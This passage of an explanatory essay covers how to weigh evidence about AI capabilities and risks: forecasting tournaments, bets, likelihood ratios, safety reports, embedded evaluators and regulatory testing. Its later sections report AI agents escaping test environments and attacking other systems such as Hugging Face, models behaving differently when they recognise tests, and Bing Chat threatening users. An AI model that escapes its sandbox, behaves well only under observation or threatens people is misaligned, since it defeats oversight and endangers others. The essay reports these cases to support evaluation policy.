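In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried the method on the much larger question of whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

The project recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about the risk. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting competitions, and the other two were domain experts. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, had recommended some of them.

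The participants read background material, argued on an online forum and had a video call every two weeks with an opponent. On the calls, they had to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes, which are questions due to be answered by 2030 whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers turned 33 of these into questions for forecasts of about ten minutes each, and developed the most promising into four questions for forecasts of about an hour each. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

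| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Highest forecast | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The sceptics' median forecast rose while their mean fell, so the group did not clearly move in either direction. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. But three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk more seriously after GPT-4's release, a reason unrelated to the sceptics' arguments.

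Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why so little changed. In a survey at the end, each side listed the other's best arguments much as the other side did. Most participants were satisfied with the opposing group, although a few complained of being misunderstood.

The long time horizon explains more of the disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated how far resolving each crux should be expected to move people. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

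Probability theory also limits how much a sceptic can expect to change their forecast. Someone's forecast today should equal the average of the forecasts they expect to make later. A sceptic who now says 0.1% can therefore expect at most a 10% chance of later saying 1%, because any higher chance would push the average above 0.1%. Moving from 0.1% to 25% would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 330, and arguments the sceptic had mostly heard before could not be that strong.

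The two groups also differed in what they counted as evidence. The concerned participants gave weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. The sceptics wanted real demonstrations of dangerous abilities and tended to assume that the world changes slowly. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100 (the median probability was 90% among sceptics and 88% among the concerned). But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

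Over a thousand years the gap was much smaller. The median concerned participant put the chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI at 40%, and the median sceptic put it at 30%. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." So the groups disagreed more about when AI would become dangerous than about whether it would.

The project had only 22 participants, and the organisers chose them for their strong disagreement, so a different group might have changed their forecasts more. But it was a serious attempt, and it suggests that even able, well-informed opponents will not settle a question whose answer is decades away. The METR crux looks like a more promising test because it concerns what an AI can do, and both groups said the answer would affect their forecasts.

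### Joint statements

Two groups published rival accounts of AI's future in April 2025. *AI 2027* describes a rapid acceleration once AI automates AI research. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. Members of both groups spent two days at a workshop in July 2025 looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none.

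In November the two sides published a list of agreements in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Nicholas Carlini, who later built a C compiler with Claude agents, wrote the first draft. Both sides thought AI might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but might still fail at the end of 2029 at simple jobs such as booking a flight. Both also thought current AI systems should not have autonomous control of critical systems. They disagreed about how large the gap is between benchmark scores and real-world usefulness, and about what will happen after the next few years.

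The statement also shows that opponents can be wrong together. Both sides expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. In May 2026, six months after they published the statement, OpenAI announced that its model had found a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture. Neither side seems to have expected results like this so soon, though someone could argue that mathematics is not science or that people still chose the problem. Two people who usually disagree may make the same prediction because they reached it independently, but they may also share a blind spot.

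Short-term forecasts are a poor way to tell such camps apart. Epoch AI analysed 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025, collected in a survey by AI Digest. Those who expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030 predicted faster progress on benchmarks than the others, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The median forecast for the best FrontierMath score was 40%, close to the actual 40.7%, but the median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, well below the actual $30.4 billion.

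Both sides of the joint statement said they were working together on measures that would show earlier which of their two predicted futures is coming. Mixed teams such as CRUX, which includes Kapoor, come closer to an adversarial collaboration because they run tests as well as compare opinions. Some collaborators also recorded predictions before CRUX's study of AI-written research papers.

### Public bets

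To make a bet, the two sides must agree on a claim, a date and a way to decide who won, but not on an explanation. In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet a reader $100 that AI image generators would be able to draw complicated scenes correctly by June 2025. They chose five prompts, such as a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. The generator would get ten tries at each, and Alexander would win if, for three of the five prompts, at least one picture was right in every detail. The two also named a judge in case they disagreed.

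Three months later, Alexander declared victory based on pictures from Google's Imagen. Because the terms were in writing, readers could reject the claim on the grounds that the pictures did not meet them, and Alexander accepted that the announcement was premature. In July 2025 Alexander declared victory again, using pictures from a newer OpenAI model.

Those terms came close to testing only whether a generator could ever draw the scenes correctly. If it drew each scene correctly one time in five, and its tries were independent, Alexander would have won about 99% of the time.

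The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage made a broader bet, which is still open. They list ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* If AI systems can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. A panel of judges will decide.

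Brundage would need to be about 91% sure of winning for those stakes to be fair, so the odds publicly indicate his confidence. In a January 2025 snapshot of Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance. That figure is nearly two years old and should carry little weight now. Marcus also predicted that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, according to *2025 in AI predictions*.

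Some of the tasks are easier to judge than others. A computer can check whether a system has turned a written mathematical proof into a formal one, but whether a screenplay is good enough for an Oscar is a matter of taste, so the result of the bet could depend on who is on the panel. Because the bet has a threshold, Brundage would also lose just as much with seven tasks done as with none, although seven would be much better evidence for his view of AI.

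### When a joint test is worth the trouble

Existence claims rarely need an adversarial collaboration, because critics can often check the result themselves. The method suits ceiling claims much better, because those who say a system can do a task can handle the elicitation while their opponents choose the tasks. It also suits uplift claims, where the two sides often use different measures. If METR's critics and supporters agreed beforehand whether to measure hours per task, accepted changes or finished software, they could not later switch to whichever measure favoured them.

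The sides must also expect clearly different results. If one predicts that an agent will succeed on 70% of tasks and the other predicts 30%, about nine tasks will typically be enough to favour the correct prediction by 20 to 1. If they predict 60% and 50%, they will typically need about 150 tasks. If each task cost $1,000, the amount CRUX spent on its app experiment, the first test would cost about $9,000 and the second about $150,000. Opponents who talk before testing tend to narrow their claims, which makes the remaining disagreement more expensive to settle.

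Running the test requires access to the system, which usually means the vendor must take part or have released the model. A vendor that takes part can withdraw, so the agreement should let the other side publish the results collected up to that point.

Speed is the hardest condition to meet. Gayet and colleagues published their objection in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the joint paper came out in June 2026. The delay did no harm because human perception hardly changes in three and a half years. The same delay in a dispute about what ChatGPT could do would have produced a verdict on a version that nobody used any more.

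Opponents can avoid this by making the claim about the best system available on a given date, as both bets did, rather than about a named model. They can also agree on the tasks, graders and predictions once, then rerun the same test whenever a new model comes out, so they don't have to repeat the negotiation, which is the slow part. The arbiter would need to keep the tasks private and run the models, so that no vendor could train on the tasks.

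## How should a policymaker combine the evidence and act on it?

Joint tests take a long time to arrange, and officials often have to act sooner. On 2 December 2026, the US government said that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. The National Security Agency advised an immediate move to newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had independently found flaws in some of the encryption used online, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #87*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety.

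The agency did not need to know how often AI models find such weaknesses. An attacker needs only one that works, and replacing encryption across a country takes years, so a claim that a model had found one was enough reason to start.

### Match the claim to the decision

Security planners need existence claims (that some AI can do a task) to decide when to strengthen a defence, and ceiling claims (that no AI can) to decide when they can safely leave one alone. A hospital that keeps an old computer network because "no AI could break into it" is relying on a ceiling claim, which may turn out to be false when the next model is released.

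In 2025, several AI companies added safeguards to new models because tests failed to rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The tests had not proved that the models would help, but the companies judged that the remaining possibility justified the safeguards.

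Someone buying a system needs to know its success rate on their own tasks. Stanford HAI distinguishes a criterion, which a tester can measure directly, from a construct, which is an abstract quality such as "reasoning". For example, an office can check the criterion "sends 80% of our letters to the right department" on a random sample of last month's letters, but no single score can establish the construct "understands tax law". A buyer who writes the contract around criteria avoids most of the argument about what a benchmark measures.

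Labour policy depends on how much AI raises productivity across whole jobs. Benchmark scores are poor evidence of that, and so are gains on single tasks. Programmers with AI agents, for example, wrote over eight times as much code but released only 20% more software. A labour ministry also needs to know how many people use the tools. If one worker in ten uses a tool that makes them 30% more productive, the output of the whole workforce rises by only 3%. Bengio and colleagues report that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

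### Combining evidence of unequal quality

A benefits agency is thinking of buying a system that reads letters and sends each one to a department. The vendor claims it picks the right department 80% of the time. The agency's staff suspect the rate is 50%, which they think is four times as likely as 80%. Their evidence is the vendor's published figure, a recording of one success, and an independent test in which the system got 17 out of 20 letters right.

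| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds on 80% | Probability of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| The vendor's figure | 3 | 0.75 to 1 | 43% |
| The recording | 1.2 | 0.9 to 1 | 47% |
| The independent test | 189 | 170 to 1 | 99% |

The likelihood ratio of 3 is a judgement. It would be right if a vendor with an 80% system had a 90% chance of publishing such a figure, and a vendor with a 50% system had a 30% chance of doing so through a favourable harness or a careful choice of tasks. The 1.2 is roughly the ratio for one reported success when the vendor made two or three undisclosed tries.

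The 189 comes from arithmetic. Each success is 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, times as probable if the vendor is right, and each failure is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, times as probable:

1.6^17 × 0.4^3 ≈ 189

The test is therefore far stronger evidence than everything the vendor supplied. But how strongly it favours the vendor's claim depends on the alternative. If the staff had suspected a true rate of 65%, the same 17 successes would have favoured the claim by only about 6 to 1.

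### Doubt about a test limits what it can prove

The staff now discover that the tester took the 20 letters from a collection that has been on the internet for a year. They think there is a 10% chance that the letters leaked into the system's training data. If so, the system would get 80% of them right even if it got only 50% of new letters right.

If the claim is false, the good result now has two possible explanations, luck and a leak. Luck is improbable, but a leak has a 10% chance. Let L be the likelihood ratio from a sound test and d the chance that the test is unsound in this way. Then:

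adjusted ratio = 1 / (d + (1 − d)/L)

With d at 10%, the ratio falls from L = 189 to about 9.5. The odds on the vendor's claim are then about 8.6 to 1, a probability of about 90%, instead of 170 to 1.

The adjusted ratio cannot exceed 1/d, however large L becomes. Doubt about a test's validity therefore limits how strongly its results can support a claim, as the table shows.

| Chance that the test is unsound | 17 successes in 20 | 34 successes in 40 | Limit for any number of trials |
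|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 189 | 36,000 | None |
| 1% | 66 | 100 | 100 |
| 5% | 18 | 20 | 20 |
| 10% | 9.5 | 10 | 10 |
| 20% | 4.9 | 5 | 5 |

Testing the system on another 20 letters from the same collection, with the same score, would raise the agency's odds only from 8.6 to 9. Testing it on ten newly written letters, with eight correct, would raise them to about 59. Once a test is reasonably large, an agency usually learns more by spending money on removing doubts about the test than on extra trials.

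Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the pieces of evidence do not share a flaw. If the vendor had used the same leaked letters to get its 80%, the leak would explain both the vendor's figure and the independent test result. The combined ratio for the two results could then be no more than 10, and the odds could not exceed 3 to 1. Ten reports of high scores on one leaked benchmark have the same weakness.

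Test questions do leak. OpenAI's GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site, but none of ten recent ones, as Truong, Wang and colleagues recount in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* They recommend keeping a test's questions private while publishing its design, including what it is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. The SAT, the American college entrance test, works this way. AI tests need stricter secrecy, because querying a commercial model sends every question to the company that runs it.

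Private questions raise a different doubt because outsiders cannot check them for mistakes. Outsiders could not have found the 24 faulty tasks in the airline benchmark if its owner had kept the tasks secret and let no auditor see them.

The cap also applies to reassuring results. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. If a dangerous model had a 10% chance of behaving well only because it recognised the test, a clean result could favour "safe" over "dangerous" by at most 10 to 1, however many scenarios the testers ran.

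### How sure is sure enough?

The probability that a claim is true does not tell an official what to do. That also depends on what each mistake would cost. If F is the loss from acting on a false claim, and M is the loss from failing to act on a true one, acting has the lower expected loss when:

odds that the claim is true > F / M

If the benefits agency signs a long contract and the system turns out to be right only half the time, correcting the mistakes will cost €4 million. If it turns down a system that succeeds 80% of the time, it will miss €1 million in savings. It should therefore sign only if the odds that the system succeeds 80% of the time, rather than half, are better than 4 to 1. The vendor's figure and recording give odds of only 0.9 to 1. The independent test gives odds of 8.6 to 1 even after the allowance for a leak, which is high enough to sign unless the vendor's figure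 came from the same letters.

A three-month trial with an exit clause is justified at much lower odds. If the trial would lose €200,000 with a poor system and gain €300,000 with a good one, the agency should start it when the odds that the system is good exceed 0.67 to 1. The vendor's evidence alone is enough to put the odds above that level. The trial would also measure the success rate on the agency's own letters.

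The hospital's threshold is lower still. Replacing its network would cost €2 million and would prevent €40 million in damage if AI agents can break in, so the hospital should replace it if the probability that they can is above 5%. One well-documented break-in to a similar network could be enough evidence for that decision, although the same demonstration would not justify a purchase.

The hospital can act without a precise probability, because it needs to know only whether the probability is above or below 5%. If its advisers' estimates run from 10% to 60%, it should act now, and more research on the probability would be wasted. If they run from 1% to 20%, better evidence could change the decision and may be worth paying for. Some critics object that nobody can know these probabilities. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes Arvind Narayanan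 and Sayash Kapoor, who call estimates of the risk from artificial general intelligence "not meaningful" because no past data exist to calibrate them. That is a serious problem for a forecast about 2100, but less so for a decision that needs only a rough range.

The formula is easy to abuse because a large enough imagined disaster can justify any precaution. A policymaker can guard against this by estimating the precaution's downsides just as seriously. For example, blocking a useful medical system on a 1% suspicion may harm more patients than it protects.

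### Should governments wait for better evidence?

Bengio and colleagues call the general form of this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Their review deliberately makes no policy recommendations.

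People who want to wait before regulating AI often appeal to evidence-based policy. In 2024 California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a safety bill for large AI models, and said the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that governments should not depart from existing regulation until they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers wrote that policymakers who pursue "highly committal" policies should have strong evidence of the risks.

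Casper and colleagues reply that the existing evidence is biased, so a government that acts only on it will systematically neglect some risks. Companies disclose selectively. For example, Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Harms to society are also harder to measure than test scores, and companies that stand to lose from regulation pay for much of the research.

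Their example of a disaster without precedent is the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth. The successes encouraged engineers to neglect warnings, but nine successful flights are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28%.

Casper and colleagues' main proposal distinguishes substantive rules from process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient, while process rules govern how developers go about it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts. Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process measures, including registering advanced models with the government, independent risk assessments, reports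 of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025 they judged that the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15 and the UK only one, its AI Security Institute.

Casper and colleagues also compare today's calls for evidence with those of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, and invite readers to guess which quotation came from which debate. The history is a good reason to ask who benefits from delay. But the similar wording is weak evidence of stalling, because someone who sincerely wanted more evidence would use much the same words.

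They say the burden on companies is limited because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to do the most demanding things on the list, but this does not address the burden on smaller developers. They call the downside of registration "practically negligible" without measuring it. Another objection is that disclosure rules could lead to stricter regulation later. They reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded officials, and that a democratic society should not need protection from information.

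The two camps are closer than their slogans suggest. In 2025 Bommasani's group of 17, joined by three new members, called on governments to help produce evidence faster through incentives for testing before release, more public disclosure, monitoring after release and legal protection for outside researchers. They also acknowledged that tobacco companies had used inconclusive studies to hold off regulation. Casper and colleagues had criticised five of the original 17 for not disclosing ties to companies, and the new paper lists such ties.

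People still disagree mostly about when substantive rules should begin. The group suggests if-then rules, which fix in advance the response to a stated finding. For example, a government might decide now that if an independent trial shows that a model triples novices' success at a dangerous laboratory task, the developer must add specified safeguards before release. People can agree to this rule whether they expect that result next year or never. The rule works only if somebody runs the trial and reports it in enough detail for others to judge.

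### What a company's safety report should contain

Companies usually publish their tests for dangerous abilities in a model report, also called a system card. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a checklist for such reports, starting with benchmarks on chemical and biological weapons. They developed it with 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. Among other things, a report should state:

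- which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability
- how the testers elicited the model's best performance, and which safeguards were on
- how many runs they made, and how uncertain the scores are
- how well people do on the same test
- what evidence would have led the company to a different conclusion, and whether it wrote that down beforehand.

Some details could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a company leave those out of its report, show them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in the report.

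The checklist covers only how well a company reports a test, so a badly designed test could still pass. Good reporting lets a reader estimate the chance that the test is unsound (d in the benefits agency example) instead of guessing it.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the checklist to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report met the criterion in part or in full, so the companies could improve a good deal by copying one another. No report met the other seven. None fully described its elicitation or stated what evidence would have changed its conclusion.

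Leaving out such details can hide a real change. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, the same as its older model o1, so a reader would have concluded that the ability had stopped improving. But OpenAI had used an easy version, in which the model picks one correct answer from a list. When the test's makers later used their recommended version, which requires the model to identify every correct answer, o3 beat o1 by 44% to 35%.

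Gemini's report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, the model scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. However, the experts had taken a harder version of one of the six tests.

Reed and Righetti helped write the checklist, and McCaslin was its lead author, so they were not neutral judges of whether it asks for the right things. They did send their assessments to the companies for comment. All three reports date from spring 2025, before the checklist existed, and reporting may have improved since. Thin reporting also occurs outside weapons tests. *Evaluation Cards* examined about 102,000 published results on 635 benchmarks and found that 96.5% of them lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party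 had reported a score.

Governments can ask for better reports without passing a law by making an outside test or a completed checklist a condition of their contracts. The history of car safety ratings suggests that companies may come to accept such requirements. When Euro NCAP began publishing crash-test ratings in 1997, manufacturers complained that no car could earn the top score. Volvo earned it five months later, and good ratings now help to sell cars.

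### Evaluators inside the company

Even a full report covers only the tests a company chose to describe. Until recently, outside testers typically received a nearly finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why that is not enough. A model may do harm inside the company long before release. Many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. And models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo's main example is an incident that a test of the finished model could not have caught. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

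On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR staff access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Anthropic wants outsiders to see that material and publish their conclusions.

METR, an outside organization, had already reviewed Anthropic's claims. In its review of an argument about the risk from AI that automates research, METR (2026) published its original assessment, an update, and an appendix on how the two differed, so readers could see where the reviewers' judgment had changed.

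Under the new arrangement, six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to a Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, as long as it does not reveal the removed information.

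These terms matter because, if a company could remove anything it liked, readers would have to wonder whether every gap hid a bad result. The categories are fixed in advance and do not depend on whether a finding is embarrassing, and a company that misuses them risks an objection from METR.

OpenAI followed in November with embedded assessments by Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says they can publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert their own controls during training, testing and internal use. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that being able to describe publicly the limits on its work is an essential part of the agreement.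 Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September to give outsiders "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI acted voluntarily, but concludes that the pilot falls short of Altman's pledge. The right to ask for delays could matter more than the redactions, because a finding about a model is much less useful to a buyer or regulator if it appears after the next model has replaced it.

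Access to the training data can strengthen the evidence more than a larger test would. If an evaluator searched that data for the benefits agency's 20 letters and found none, the estimated probability of a leak might fall from 10% to 1%. That would raise the test's likelihood ratio from 9.5 to 66 without any more trials.

Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking, where regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. The access is comparable, but the evaluators are less independent. Bank examiners work for the regulator, and the bank cannot remove them. Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators and can decline to renew the arrangement, which gives the evaluators some reason to avoid conflict with the companies. These arrangements also provide no information about companies that admit no outside evaluators.

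### Legal powers to test

A regulator with legal powers can test models from unwilling companies. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their providers. The largest fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's August 2026 article *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*.

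A regulator that can demand a result, or run the test itself, doesn't need to guess why a company has not published it. The regulator could also require companies to register each test for dangerous abilities before running it, which would give it records like those the US Food and Drug Administration has of drug trials. It would then know how many tests the published ones were selected from.

The American government has acted with less public process. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request, to allow time to test its capabilities. The government had earlier told Anthropic to restrict Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over hacking concerns, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #77*. A short delay like this fits the expected-loss rule well, since it is easy to reverse and a released model can be hard to recall.

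It is harder to judge whether the government applies the same standard to every company. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House announced a framework for evaluating advanced models in August but decided not to publish it. Secrecy keeps the test questions from leaking into training data, but it does more harm when it covers the thresholds, because outsiders then cannot check whether officials set them before or after seeing the results.

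Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the AI Act's research exemption puts such internal testing outside the Commission's reach. If they are right, the Commission could examine a model once it was on sale, but not during internal testing, when those agents escaped.
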